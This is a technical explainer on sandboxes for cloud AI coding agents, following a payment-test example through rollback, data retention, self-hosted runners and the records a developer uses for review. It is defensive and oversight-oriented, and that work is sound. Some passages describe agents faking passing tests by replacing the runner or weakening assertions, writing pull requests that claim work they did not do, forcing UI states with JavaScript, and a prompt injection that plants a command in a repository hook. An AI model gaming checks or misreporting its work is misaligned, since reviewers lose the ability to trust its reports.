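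Readie is good evidence that a throwaway machine can start quickly. Its snapshots contain common packages and nothing from anyone's task, so they avoid most of the leftovers that worry security teams. Still, the scripts come largely from data science, where a few packages such as pandas are very common. Snapshots planned from public code wouldn't include the payment project's private library, and Readie doesn't clone repositories or start databases.

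### Undoing changes outside the sandbox

DeltaBox can restore a machine perfectly, but changes the agent made outside the machine remain. If the agent updated an external customer database and saved a report about it on the machine, restoring the machine to its earlier state removes the report but not the update.

Planarian tries to reverse both. It takes incremental snapshots of files and processes, and passes the agent's MCP calls through a proxy that records how to undo each type of call it supports. For a database, the proxy saves the old values in the same transaction that changes them. To return to a saved state, which Guo and colleagues call a "statepoint", Planarian restores the local snapshot and then carries out the recorded reversals. It also gives the agent a description of the restored state and of what happened on earlier attempts. Without this description, the agent might rely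 on edits that the conversation still describes but that no longer exist.

In a tree search over system-administration tasks, Planarian took snapshots ten times faster than a baseline that copied all files and processes each time. Managing state added 1–3% to completion times in system and database administration. In a Mario game, an agent using Planarian achieved a 15-fold higher score than an agent with no saved states, which is better evidence for the value of being able to retry than for Planarian's particular design.

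Reversing an action requires a new action, and some actions have no good reversal. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient may have already read the first message and acted on it. It can't remove code that has leaked to a stranger's server. A refund returns the money, but the payment provider's records still show both the charge and the refund. A reversal can also conflict with other people's work, for example if a colleague has since edited the same database row.

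The payment test shows another gap, because it contacts Stripe directly from a Python program, while Planarian records changes that the agent makes through MCP. Rolling back to a statepoint would restore `charges.py` but leave every simulated charge in Stripe's test records. A company needs a check, such as human approval, before any action that can't be reversed.

### The payment test, paused overnight

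Suppose the agent has edited `charges.py` but hasn't pushed the change, and at 6 p.m. it asks the developer whether refunds should use the same code. The developer answers at 9 the next morning. The machine is running a test database. Since setup finished, the task has changed 2 GB of disk, and 5 GB of memory differs from the base image.

The provider could rebuild the machine from nothing, restore a snapshot of the disk, or restore a full snapshot that includes memory and processes. All the times and sizes in this table are illustrative:

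| | Rebuild | Disk snapshot | Full snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create or restore the machine | 20 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Clone and run the setup script | 4 minutes 40 seconds | Not needed | Not needed |
| Start the test database | 2 minutes, with loading its data | 45 seconds | Not needed |
| Total wait | 7 minutes | 1 minute | 5 seconds |
| Extra storage overnight | Almost none | 2 GB | 7 GB |
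| Unpushed edit | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Running programs | Lost | Lost | Kept |

Leaving the machine on would avoid the wait, but it costs more than any of these. Cortex gives the example of a server with 16 processors and 64 GiB of memory that costs $0.80 an hour. A sandbox of the size Anthropic provides would use a quarter of that server, so running it for 15 hours would cost about $3. Storing the full snapshot for the same time costs about a third of a cent, at two cents per gigabyte per month.

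Storage is cheap enough that the snapshot's contents matter more than its size. The full snapshot contains everything the programs had in memory, including customer records that the test database had loaded. It also contains the Stripe key if the key was in an environment variable, but only a placeholder if the sandbox used credential injection.

A full snapshot can also restore programs after the outside systems they depend on have changed. Any connection to Stripe will have closed during the night. If the provider paused the machine in the middle of a charge, the test will resume with a network error that doesn't show whether the charge went through. Pausing between commands avoids most of these problems, and both DeltaBox and Planarian save state at those points. Both kinds of snapshot also keep yesterday's package versions, while a rebuild can pick up a security fix released overnight.

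For this job, the disk snapshot is the best choice. It preserves the edit and saves six of the seven minutes without storing the contents of memory. A full snapshot makes more sense when a program is slow to warm up, or when the agent has spent hours getting a bug to appear in a running process. Rebuilding is good enough if the agent pushes its work before it pauses, which it should do under any of the three policies.

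Real services don't always let the developer choose. On Mistral, the three-hour limit would end the session at about 9 p.m., so the developer would have to start again from whatever was on GitHub. Docker would keep the disk unless the developer had set the timer to delete the sandbox. Claude Code would behave like the disk snapshot if the paused machine survived the night and like the rebuild if it didn't. Cognition says Devin saves the full state.

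### How long transcripts outlive the machine

If the payment test prints a customer's email address, that address goes into the transcript, which can last for years even if the machine is deleted by the next morning.

Anthropic's *Data policies* in May 2026 set a 30-day retention period for Claude Code data on personal plans, or five years if the user lets Anthropic train models on the data. The standard period for companies was also 30 days. But elsewhere Anthropic says that commercial products with saved conversations keep coding sessions in the product, where users can delete them. A company relying on the 30-day figure would need to ask which rule covers its cloud sessions. Companies with zero data retention can't use cloud sessions.

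Deleting a Claude Code session permanently removes its data. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted conversation on a personal plan is removed from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end storage within 30 days. If the developer has continued the session in a terminal, the laptop also has a copy.

Anthropic's promise about the code itself has become vaguer. In 2025, Anthropic stated in its *Data policies* that it automatically deleted the cloned repository after the session completed. By May 2026, it had removed that sentence and put the code under the same retention rules as the session data. This fits a product that now pauses machines and restores them later.

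Environments are harder to remove than sessions, because a user can archive one that runs on Anthropic's machines but cannot delete it. Anyone who put a registry key in the setup script should therefore remove it before archiving the environment, and revoke the key too. They should also delete network secrets before archiving, because these stay attached to sessions that are still running in an archived environment.

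Claude Tag lets a team work with Claude in Slack and uses the same cloud machines. During the beta, Anthropic keeps Claude Tag's transcripts until someone deletes them, and deleting a message in Slack doesn't remove it from a transcript that already includes it. Running the agent locally doesn't necessarily shorten retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for transcripts of local sessions captured for the Compliance API, which companies use to review their staff's work with Claude.

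Some services haven't let users delete their sessions. In June 2026, users reported in *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history* that they could archive a Codex Cloud session but found no way to delete it. Cursor confirmed in *Retention of cloud agent sessions* that its own cloud agents have the same limitation. It stores transcripts and virtual machine snapshots with no published time limit and no setting for companies to impose one. Cursor's Privacy Mode prevents model providers from storing prompts and code, but it doesn't apply to these stored transcripts and snapshots.

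The customer that had asked Cursor about this wanted to delete everything after two weeks to a month. With that guarantee, it would have given its agents access to much more of its data, possibly including customer records. For the payment job, filling the test database with invented customers is safer on any of these services.

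## Who sets the boundary when companies host the sandbox themselves

During 2026, Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI all began to let customers run sandboxes on their own machines, which gives a company direct control over deletion and network access. Customers who stay on a vendor's machines have to rely on its settings, and more people can change those than a security team might expect. For a Claude Code session on Anthropic's machines, control is split like this:

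| Who | What they control | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Base image, machine size, proxies | See which hosts a task really needs |
| Organisation Owner | Managed settings, shared environments, the default environment | Impose one allowlist on everybody |
| Creator of a personal environment | Its network access, variables and setup script | Edit a shared environment, unless they are an Owner |
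| Anyone who can merge code | Hooks and permission rules in the repository | Change the environment's network access |
| The agent | Files, packages and processes on the machine | Edit settings stored outside the machine |

### Managed settings and shared environments

Managed settings are rules for Claude Code that an organisation sets and its developers can't override. Companies often install them on laptops as a file or through device-management software. According to Anthropic's *managed settings*, a hosted cloud session doesn't read settings installed in either way, so its policy has to come from server-managed settings. An Owner edits these in Anthropic's admin console. Anthropic's *server managed settings* advises companies that use cloud sessions to configure server-managed settings as well as those on laptops. Without server-managed settings, a company that has locked down every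 laptop may have no policy in the cloud. Claude Tag sessions don't receive server-managed settings.

An Owner can also create environments for the whole organisation. Members can use them and read a summary of their configuration, but can't edit them. Members can still choose their personal environments, which appear in the same menu. The Owner can set a default, but it applies only until a member picks another environment.

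Administrators therefore can't impose an allowlist. Anthropic stated in November 2026 that administrators have no organisation-level list to push to members' environments, and that no server-managed setting adds domains to an environment's allowlist. An Owner could build a shared environment for payment work that reaches only Stripe and the private registry, but a developer could still create a personal environment with full access and run the same repository there. GitHub's organisation-wide firewall settings for Copilot give administrators more control.

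An Owner's one alternative is to hide all Anthropic-hosted environments from the organisation. That leaves only environments on the company's own machines, where the company's firewall applies to everyone, but someone then has to run those machines.

Cursor keeps versions of its cloud environments and an audit record of changes to them. If someone opens network access to get a test working and forgets to close it, an administrator can find the change and restore the earlier version. A team using Claude Code can track its setup commands by keeping them in the repository, where Git records who changed them, but the network settings are still set in Anthropic's menus.

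### Hooks in the repository

A repository can contain hooks in its `.claude/settings.json` file, and Claude Code runs them inside the session. A security team might use one to block certain commands. But in a hosted session with several repositories, Claude Code doesn't load hooks from any of them, so if a developer adds the company's shared library to the payment session, the hook no longer blocks those commands. Hooks in server-managed settings still run, so security hooks belong there.

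The agent can edit the same file. Suppose a prompt injection gets it to add a command to a start-up hook, and a reviewer focused on `charges.py` merges the change. The command could then run in colleagues' later sessions, including those on their laptops, because repository hooks work locally and in the cloud. Destroying the sandbox doesn't undo the change, which has already left the sandbox through Git. Reviewers should treat any edit to the `.claude` folder as a change to the boundary.

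### Three meanings of "self-hosted"

In March 2026, Cursor began letting customers run its cloud agents on their own machines. Anthropic added self-hosted sandboxes to Claude Managed Agents in May and opened self-hosted environments for Claude Code in August. OpenAI added its own version to its Agents API in September. In November, Anthropic began a private beta in which customers run all of Managed Agents except the model.

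Anthropic alone uses the term for three different arrangements, shown here below its ordinary hosted service:

| Option | Agent loop | Commands and files | Session log | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents, hosted | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Managed Agents, self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic | Customer | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, self-hosted environment | Customer | Customer | Anthropic | Anthropic, or the customer's Amazon or Google cloud account |
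| Managed Agents, fully self-hosted | Customer | Customer | Customer | A provider the customer chooses |

With a self-hosted sandbox, only tool execution moves to the customer's side. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a queue that Anthropic keeps for each environment. The customer runs a worker, a program that claims a session from the queue and downloads the agent's skills and memory. Claude, which still runs on Anthropic's side, then requests tool calls, and the worker runs each one and sends back the result. If no worker is available, the session waits in the queue instead of failing.

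The customer has to supply the files too. Anthropic mounts repositories in its own sandboxes, but its API rejects a session that attaches one to a self-hosted sandbox. For the payment job, the company could put the commit ID in the session's metadata and write a script that fetches that version before the agent starts.

OpenAI's Agents SDK had already separated the loop from the tools, though its customers had to run the loop themselves. VentureBeat's *claude agents can finally connect to enterprise apis without leaking credentials* is therefore not quite right to present this separation as something OpenAI's approach lacked.

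Claude Code's self-hosted environments also move the agent loop, because Claude Code runs it where the files are. Anthropic keeps the queue, the web interface and the stored transcript.

### Claude Code's runner, step by step

Suppose only machines inside the company's network can reach its private registry. The company creates a self-hosted environment and installs a runner, the program that will execute sessions, on one of its own machines. Anthropic describes what happens when a developer starts the payment job:

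1. The developer selects the company's environment, and Anthropic puts the session in that environment's queue.
2. The runner regularly polls `api.anthropic.com` for work over an outbound HTTPS connection. If it has room, it claims the session and holds a lease on it, which reserves the session for that runner.
3. The runner clones the payment repository, using Git credentials that the company has configured.
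4. The runner starts a Claude Code process, which calls the model, installs the library from the internal registry and runs the tests.
5. Claude Code streams events to Anthropic, so the developer can follow the work from a browser or phone. The runner keeps polling, and each poll renews the lease.
6. When its sessions have finished, the runner exits. Software such as Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, can then start a new runner with a fresh disk.

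Every connection starts inside the company's network, so the firewall doesn't have to admit any incoming traffic from Anthropic. This makes the design easier to approve than one that needs an open port.

If the runner stops polling, its lease expires after about 60 seconds. Anthropic's server may then take a few minutes, and sometimes longer, to offer the session to another runner. A short network fault usually does no harm. Each poll times out after ten seconds, and if it fails, the runner keeps its sessions running and retries after a second or two. The wait between retries doubles after each further failure, up to 20 seconds, but shortens when the lease is about to expire.

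A crash can still destroy unpushed edits. The company can write a script that runs after each session and saves these edits to a rescue branch, which Anthropic calls the "only chance to save uncommitted work". The script can't run if the machine loses power, so for long jobs Anthropic suggests also saving copies from inside the session. If the company knows when a machine will shut down, it can give the runner an earlier retirement time. At that time, the runner stops taking new work, lets the current turn finish and releases the session, which resumes on another runner when the developer sends a message.

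### One owner per runner

A runner locks to the owner of the first session it claims, normally the developer who started that session, and accepts only that person's sessions until it exits. This keeps one developer's code away from another's even if the runner doesn't clean its disk perfectly.

Because no two developers can share a runner, a company may need more runners than the number of sessions would require. If ten developers each start one session and each runner can handle four at once, three runners would have enough capacity, but the company needs ten.

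Claude Tag weakens this separation. When Claude answers in a Slack channel, the session belongs to the Claude Tag agent instead of the person who wrote the message. A runner that handles more than one session can therefore mix work that different people requested. Companies can prevent this by setting the runner's capacity to one and letting it exit as soon as its session ends.

### How a file leaves the network

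In a self-hosted Claude Code environment, the repository checkout, build products, secrets and any files the session creates stay on the company's machines. Prompts, responses and tool results go to Anthropic, which stores the transcript.

These two lists overlap, because a tool result can contain a file. When the agent opens `charges.py`, Claude Code adds the file's text to the conversation. The text then leaves the sandbox in the request to the model and again in the event stream. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* says that tool results can include code that Claude reads. Files that the agent never opens are not sent, but during a long task the agent may open a large part of the repository.

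Command output leaves the same way, including any customer record or key that a test prints. The firewall can't block this without stopping the session, which needs its connection to Anthropic.

When a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the model requests go through its own cloud account, but the event stream still carries the conversation to Anthropic. This is presumably why organisations with zero data retention can't use self-hosted environments, even though the code runs on their own machines.

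The June version of Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* acknowledged that when a company hosts the sandbox for Managed Agents, tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic so that the model can see them. The files stay on the company's disk, but their contents go to Anthropic whenever the agent reads them. A company that forbids its source code to leave its network therefore needs a model it can run there. Some accounts obscure this transfer. The Decoder's *anthropic adds self hosted sandboxes and mcp tunnels to claude managed agents* relays Anthropic's assurance that files and repositories never leave the company's environment. Red Hat, which helps maintain software for securing these sandboxes, writes that "everything that matters stays inside your perimeter".

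Anthropic also offers an optional Git proxy, so the company doesn't have to keep GitHub credentials on the runner, but clones and pushes then pass through Anthropic's servers. The company can avoid that by giving the runner its own narrowly limited credentials.

### What the customer has to secure

A company that hosts the sandbox itself sets the network boundary and is responsible for enforcing it. When Anthropic hosts the sandbox, it supplies a fresh virtual machine for each session and applies the allowlist. For self-hosted environments, Anthropic tells operators to block all outbound traffic by default and permit only the hosts that sessions need, but says the product can't verify or enforce this. Claude Code can run shell commands without asking in these sessions, so if the operator forgets to set up the firewall, the agent can try to contact any host the network can reach.

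Most cloud servers can request credentials for the machine itself from a special internal address, `169.254.169.254`. If the runner's machine has permission to read the company's storage, an agent could request those credentials and use them to read the storage too. A firewall around the subnet doesn't intercept this traffic, so the operator has to block it at the container or configure the cloud service to refuse it.

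Any member of a company's Anthropic organisation can start a session in any of its self-hosted environments. If an Owner connects Claude Tag channels to one, then by default anyone in the connected Slack workspace can start work there, even without a Claude account. If the payments team puts a runner beside its customer database, for example, a colleague in marketing could start a session on it and ask Claude to query anything the machine can reach. Locking a runner to one account controls whose sessions that machine accepts, but not who can send work to the environment. Anthropic advises companies to keep data and credentials off a runner unless everyone with access to the environment may read them.

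The runner also needs a secret to identify itself to Anthropic. If the company keeps a fixed group of runners, this secret is on every machine, where the agent's commands can read it. Anyone who stole it could register another runner and collect colleagues' sessions from the queue. It is safer to start a new runner for each session. A separate machine, which never runs the agent's code, keeps the secret and gives each runner a single-use work order.

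Network secrets aren't available in self-hosted environments, so the company has to find another way to protect its Stripe key. It can write a wrapper script that runs just before Claude Code, checks who started the session, and obtains temporary credentials for that person. The agent can still read those credentials, though they soon expire. To keep the Stripe key out of the sandbox altogether, the company must run its own proxy that adds the key to outgoing requests.

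Some of the defaults are too permissive for production. Anthropic recommends a new container for every session, but its sample configurations for Kubernetes and Docker Compose let one runner handle four sessions at once. The runner scans repository settings for dangerous entries, such as those that allow edits to files outside the session's workspace or turn off Claude Code's own sandbox. If it finds one, by default it logs a warning and still starts the session. It refuses only if an operator selects `enforce` mode, and even then the scan ignores hooks and rules for shell commands.

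The operator can put a managed settings file in the runner's image, but Claude Code ignores most of that file if the server-managed settings contain any policy, unless the operator opts to combine the two sources. An Owner who adds one unrelated rule in the admin console could therefore switch off restrictions that the platform team thought were in force.

Managed Agents' self-hosted sandboxes divide the work similarly. Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for the sandbox image, outbound traffic, key storage and each tool's permissions. Anthropic can't tell whether someone has tampered with the image, and it may not know that a worker's key has leaked. It also can't enforce deletion of session content that has reached the customer's worker, so the customer has to manage that copy in addition to the transcript Anthropic keeps.

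For these reasons, Anthropic recommends its own machines for most customers. For the payment job, self-hosting makes sense if outside machines can't reach the registry or the test database and the company already has a team that runs container infrastructure. If the private registry is the only obstacle, connecting a hosted sandbox to it over a private network is probably less work than self-hosting.

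### Running the whole service

The November beta goes further by letting customers host the agent loop, sandboxes, credentials and session history themselves, as Anthropic announced in *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026). Cornelißen's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) explains that an installation consists of a server, a PostgreSQL database and workers. Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs.

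The model still runs elsewhere. The customer can send requests to Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, either directly or through its own gateway. Each request contains the conversation so far, including what the agent has read. As Vonk (2026) notes in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, the organization takes on responsibility but still depends on an outside provider.

The main gain is control over the transcript, which stays in the customer's database. This version is therefore compatible with zero data retention, unlike the hosted service, and an existing agreement with Anthropic covers the model requests. But the server does not delete sessions as they age, so a company that chose self-hosting to shorten retention could keep everything forever if nobody writes a deletion policy.

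Vonk notes that when the customer sends model requests straight to Anthropic, each request carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment, and that no setting turns them off. If a safety filter declines one of these requests, a different and possibly weaker Claude model may answer instead, unless the operator has turned this fallback off. The developer would learn of the switch only by reading the session history, so a sudden drop in the quality of a fix could be hard to explain.

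Customers also lose some features. The beta lacks scheduled deployments and webhooks, which notify other software when something happens in a session, and it can't import existing agents or sessions. Cornelißen adds that customers with different levels of trust need separate installations, and that Anthropic hasn't published a price.

Credential protection is also limited. Pogorelec (2026), in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, writes that the proxy adds keys only for MCP tools and "supported API calls", so a company should check every other service before an agent uses it. Customers may also have a contractual duty to act within eight hours if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software, according to a report from The New Stack that Owen (2026) relays in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*. If so, a small team would need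 somebody on call at night.

On December 1, Anthropic announced a preview of Claude Managed Agents for companies that want their cloud provider to run the service instead of running it themselves. Amazon runs it on Bedrock, according to 界面's *Anthropic推出Claude Managed Agents预览版，支持在AWS环境中运行自主AI智能体* (2026).

### Shared interfaces

A company that hosts its own sandboxes may still rent the machines, and it will want to change suppliers without rebuilding everything. Anthropic's queue makes this easier because any machine that can run a worker can take work from it. Anthropic linked to guides from four sandbox providers in June, and by late November it listed eleven platforms, including Amazon's Lambda MicroVMs. Agent Sandbox's *Self-Hosted Sandboxes* describes a similar connection for Kubernetes, in which a dispatcher takes tool calls from Anthropic's queue and sends them to isolated sandboxes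 that are already running.

But the queue belongs to one model provider. OpenSandbox, an open-source project from Alibaba, defines common calls for creating a sandbox and running commands in it, whichever agent uses it. Docker's Sandbox Kit packages an agent's tools with the hosts and credentials it needs.

These interfaces make the mechanical parts of a move easier. A common call can start the payment sandbox on a new provider, and a kit can declare that the job needs `api.stripe.com`. But the two providers may still enforce different boundaries. One firewall may permit a single path on Stripe's server while another permits the whole host, and one provider may inject the key while another puts it in a variable. The company also has to decide again who may edit those rules, because a portable configuration file is unsafe if the wrong people can change it.

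## What comes back to the developer as evidence

When the developer opens the laptop again, the sandbox that ran the payment test may no longer exist. The developer still has a branch on GitHub, a message from the agent that the test now passes, and whatever the service recorded, and must decide from these whether to merge the change.

### Who produced each record

The agent's own account is the easiest evidence to read. It includes the final message, the pull request description and the explanations the model gives before each step. This account can differ from what the agent did. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 23,247 agent-written pull requests in which the most common mismatch was a "phantom change", where the description claims work that the code doesn't contain.

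Files and output from inside the sandbox are usually better evidence than the model's summary, because a program produced them. But the agent writes and runs many of those programs, so a file called `results.xml` might come from the test runner or from a script that only writes "1 passed".

An accurately reported result can still be misleading. Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes* describes a fault in `docker exec`, which should run a program inside a chosen container. In a cloud sandbox, the command can use the surrounding virtual machine's files instead of the container's. If the payment test runs this way, it may pass against the wrong copy of `charges.py`, and the developer can't detect the mistake from the successful exit status.

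Records made outside the sandbox include the session log, proxy logs, the history on GitHub, test runs on other machines and the payment provider's records. Code in the sandbox generally can't edit these, which is one reason to keep the session log elsewhere. But most of them still contain whatever the sandbox sent. If the agent replaces the test runner with a script that prints "1 passed", the session log will contain that line. It should also contain the command that replaced the test runner, but a reviewer has to read far enough to find it.

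The log's reliability also depends on where the agent loop runs. In a Claude Code cloud session, the loop shares a virtual machine with the agent's commands, so hostile code could in principle interfere with the loop before it sends an event to the log. On OpenAI's Agents API, the agent's commands can't reach the loop.

| Record | What it can prove | What code in the sandbox could do |
|---|---|---|
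| Agent's message, pull request description | What the agent reported | Feed the model false information |
| Test output, screenshots, exported files | What a program printed or displayed | Fake or overwrite them |
| Session log | Which tools the loop called and what came back | Return false output |
| Proxy or firewall log | Which hosts the machine tried to reach | Use a route the log doesn't cover |
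| Repository history | Exactly which code reached GitHub | Push more commits, with misleading messages |
| Test run on another machine | That the pushed code passed there | Change the tests or build instructions on the branch |
| Payment provider's records | Which requests arrived with the team's key | Send extra requests |

### From cited logs to session links

The 2025 version of Codex already gave the developer evidence to check the agent's account against. When it finished a task, it committed its changes inside the container and cited terminal logs and test output, so that the developer could trace its steps. OpenAI trained the model to do this. The developer could then ask for revisions, open a pull request, or copy the diff (the lines added and removed) for local testing.

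A developer could use these citations to check a claim such as "the payment test passes" against the output. But the model chose what to cite, so someone who read only the citations would miss any failed run it left out.

In 2026, services began linking each change to the logs of the whole run. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced in March that the agent's commits would include an `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message. Copilot is the author of each commit, and the person who assigned the task appears as co-author.

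Claude Code does something similar. Each cloud session has a transcript page, and the session can read its own ID from an environment variable. When Claude creates a commit, the message ends like this:

```
Fix rounding in refund totals

Claude-Session: <link to the transcript>
```

Claude also puts the link on its own line in the pull request description. Months later, an engineer who notices a suspicious line in `charges.py` can use Git to find the commit that last changed it, then open the linked session to see which error the agent was trying to fix.

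The link works only while the provider retains the transcript, and only for reviewers with permission to read it. It stops working if the developer deletes the session. According to Anthropic, setting `attribution.sessionUrl` to `false` removes the link from both places. The trailer is ordinary text, so anyone who can write a commit message could paste in a link to a different session.

### Screen recordings

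Developers can judge changes to a user interface better by seeing the program run than by reading a transcript. On February 24, 2026, Cursor launched cloud agents that can operate a desktop and browser and return screenshots, videos and logs. Nelle and Robbins present these in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* as a way to validate an agent's work quickly. But a user reported in *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR* that the recordings never reached the pull request, and Cursor confirmed the fault.

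Cursor can now embed the recordings in GitHub pull requests if the user opts in. GitHub's image service needs public addresses, so the files get long, unguessable links that work without a login, according to Cursor's *Capabilities*. Anyone who obtained the link to a video showing real customers' payments could therefore watch it, even if the repository is private.

Cursor's own engineers rely heavily on this material. Hogan and Saripalli's *How we set up our cloud agent environment* says that cloud agents now produce more than half of the pull requests merged into the company's main repository, and that for many tasks engineers merge and deploy the changes without ever checking out the branch. That shows confidence in the recordings, but Hogan and Saripalli don't report how many of those changes later failed.

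Cognition has been more open about what goes wrong. Pesok (2026), in *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale*, describes early versions of Devin that tested unrelated parts of a product or missed the behaviour they were supposed to check. Devin now works in stages:

1. It reads the source code and writes a test plan.
2. Before each action, it notes what it expects to happen.
3. It performs the action and marks the result as passed, failed or untested.
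4. It returns a report with labelled screenshots, and a video with chapters that shortens the pauses between actions.

Pesok writes that Devin "will lie less about its findings" when it has to commit to an expected result beforehand. This makes sense, because it is harder to explain away an unexpected result after writing down the expected one, but Pesok gives no measurements.

A screenshot taken a moment too late can still miss a brief notification, so the model can't determine from the image whether it appeared. Models also sometimes run JavaScript to force the application into the desired state instead of clicking through it as a user would. The video would then show the right screen even if the button that should lead there is broken.

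A recording also can't show that the agent pushed the same code that appears on the screen. If the agent edits `charges.py` after it stops recording, the video shows an older version. And the payment test has no interface, so a video of it would show the same terminal text as the log.

### Following a run while it happens

A developer's software can also follow a run live, through a stream of events such as new text, tool calls and results. Streams break when a laptop sleeps or a server restarts, so the software needs a way to retrieve the events it missed.

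Cursor's *Cloud Agents API* gives most events an ID. After a lost connection, the developer's program reconnects and sends the last ID it received in a `Last-Event-ID` header, and Cursor continues from there. Once Cursor's retention period for events ends, the program can no longer get the individual events, but it can still get the run's status, final message, duration and branches from another endpoint.

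Text can also disappear from view when Cursor retries a failed step, because its apps rewind the stream and replace the partial output with the new attempt. Cursor keeps the conversation in append-only storage, but Ma doesn't say whether the discarded text remains available there. If the failed step had already changed a file or made a charge, the rewind wouldn't undo it, even though the text about it would be gone from view.

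If a tool's output is too large for the stream, Cursor leaves it out and sets a `truncated` flag. A program that saves the stream as evidence could therefore miss the full test log, which is often the largest output of the run. Cursor also lists branches for the whole agent, so after several runs a program can't tell from the list which run pushed which branch.

On OpenAI's Agents API, a program that loses its connection opens a new stream, holds incoming events while it downloads the saved messages and tool calls, and then combines the two. OpenAI says this recovers completed work but not every intermediate event. It also warns that an idle session or a closed stream does not prove that the work succeeded.

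### Gaps in the returned record

Reviewers use the diff more than any other record, but Anthropic lists two gaps in how Claude Code's own diff view shows changes from the base branch. Before Claude pushes, the file list includes edits it made with its editing tools, but not changes made by commands it ran, such as a code formatter. After a push, the list includes the pushed commits, but not anything Claude changed later.

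The earlier gap matters more for the payment test. An agent can change a file with a shell command as easily as with an editing tool. If it runs a command that replaces `assert total == 1999` with `assert total > 0`, the diff view may omit the test file and show only a plausible edit to `charges.py`. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to commit and push. The developer should then review the comparison on GitHub, which shows the code that will be merged.

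Moving a session can also split its record. A developer can bring a cloud session into a terminal with `--teleport`, which copies the conversation. In a long session, though, Claude Code will already have compacted the older messages into a summary, so `--teleport` copies those messages only as a summary. The originals remain in the cloud session, which doesn't receive new work from the terminal, so neither copy has the whole history. A developer who finishes the payment fix locally would need both copies to show how the fix was made.

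A run can also continue without a tool it was supposed to use. If an MCP server rejects the agent's login, Cursor skips that server's tools and continues the run. The run's dashboard shows the error as an event, but someone who reads only the pull request might miss it.

Cursor masks secrets in tool results so that the agent can't read them and they don't spread into the conversation. This is sensible, but it means the transcript may not show which key a test used.

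### Getting files out of a Docker sandbox

A code change leaves the sandbox through Git. A coverage report or a test log usually doesn't, so someone has to copy it out before the sandbox disappears. In Docker's cloud sandboxes, the developer does this from a terminal:

```
sbx --cloud cp cloud-project:/home/agent/workspace/result.json ./result.json
sbx --cloud rm cloud-project
```

The first command downloads the file. The second permanently deletes the sandbox and every file stored only there. Interactive users get a confirmation prompt, but a script can skip it with `--force`.

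The sandbox's timer, an hour by default, may also delete the sandbox and its files. A developer can keep the files by choosing the `stop` action when creating the sandbox. The `--rm` option removes the sandbox as soon as the agent session ends. If the connection drops first, Docker keeps the sandbox and prints the command to remove it.

The downloaded copy loses permissions and timestamps, and a downloaded directory also loses its empty folders and symbolic links (files that point to other files). Without its timestamp, a copied test log no longer shows when the test runner last wrote to it. Packing the files into an archive inside the sandbox before downloading them would preserve these details. Having the test print the time and the commit ID would also help, although the agent could fake both.

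A developer who wants to examine the whole machine can move the cloud sandbox to a local computer. Docker's *Move a sandbox* notes that environment variables, attached cloud volumes and network rules don't come with it. The developer can inspect the files the agent left on the disk, but rerunning the payment test locally wouldn't reproduce the conditions of the cloud run.

Cursor's arrangement is narrower. Its API lists files that the agent puts in an `artifacts/` folder, with their sizes and modification times, and creates download links for them. The links expire after 15 minutes, so a tool that saves only the link can't use it to show the file after that.

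### Provenance and signatures

Provenance is the record of where a piece of code came from. For agent-written code, this includes the agent, the model, the task and the person who started it. Session links and author fields record this information for a whole commit. Git AI, an open-source tool, tracks individual lines. It relies on supported agents to report which lines they wrote, and doesn't try to guess from how the code looks. The tool stores the result in Git notes, which are annotations attached to a commit. The notes link to transcripts kept outside the repository.

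Git AI's *Claude Code Web* explains how to use Git AI in a cloud session. A hook in the repository checks whether the session is remote and downloads Git AI if it's missing. The attribution therefore comes from software running inside the sandbox, next to the agent. That is good enough for measuring how much code agents write, but it wouldn't convincingly settle a dispute about whether an agent had tampered with something. Claude Code ignores repository hooks in hosted sessions with several repositories, so those sessions would produce no attribution unless the team installs Git AI another way.

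A digital signature shows that someone with access to a particular key signed a record and that the record hasn't changed since. A signed commit therefore protects the code and the text of its trailers from undetected changes, but it doesn't prove that the agent ran the test or that the linked session produced the commit.

A team could also put a hash of the session log in the commit message, so that anyone could later recalculate it and detect changes to the log. But if a program in the sandbox calculates the hash, the agent could alter the log beforehand, and the hash would match the altered version. In a stronger design, a service outside the sandbox would run the test and sign a statement containing the commit ID, the test command and the result. The signing key would also have to stay outside the sandbox, and the agent must not be able to have its own statements signed.

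### How people review agents' changes

These records help only if somebody looks at them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% only human reviewers and 31% both.

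The 61% figure invites the conclusion that people neglect agents' work in particular, but the comparison within the same repositories doesn't support this. Here the percentages of all pull requests are calculated from the study's counts:

| In repositories with both kinds of author | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |
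| Human reviewers only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Human comments that gave instructions to an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part about equally often in both cases, but who else took part and what people wrote differed. A quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check. The rest included messages like "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so they weren't necessarily careful reviews. The person who assigned the task may also have read the code without leaving a comment, which GitHub's records wouldn't show.

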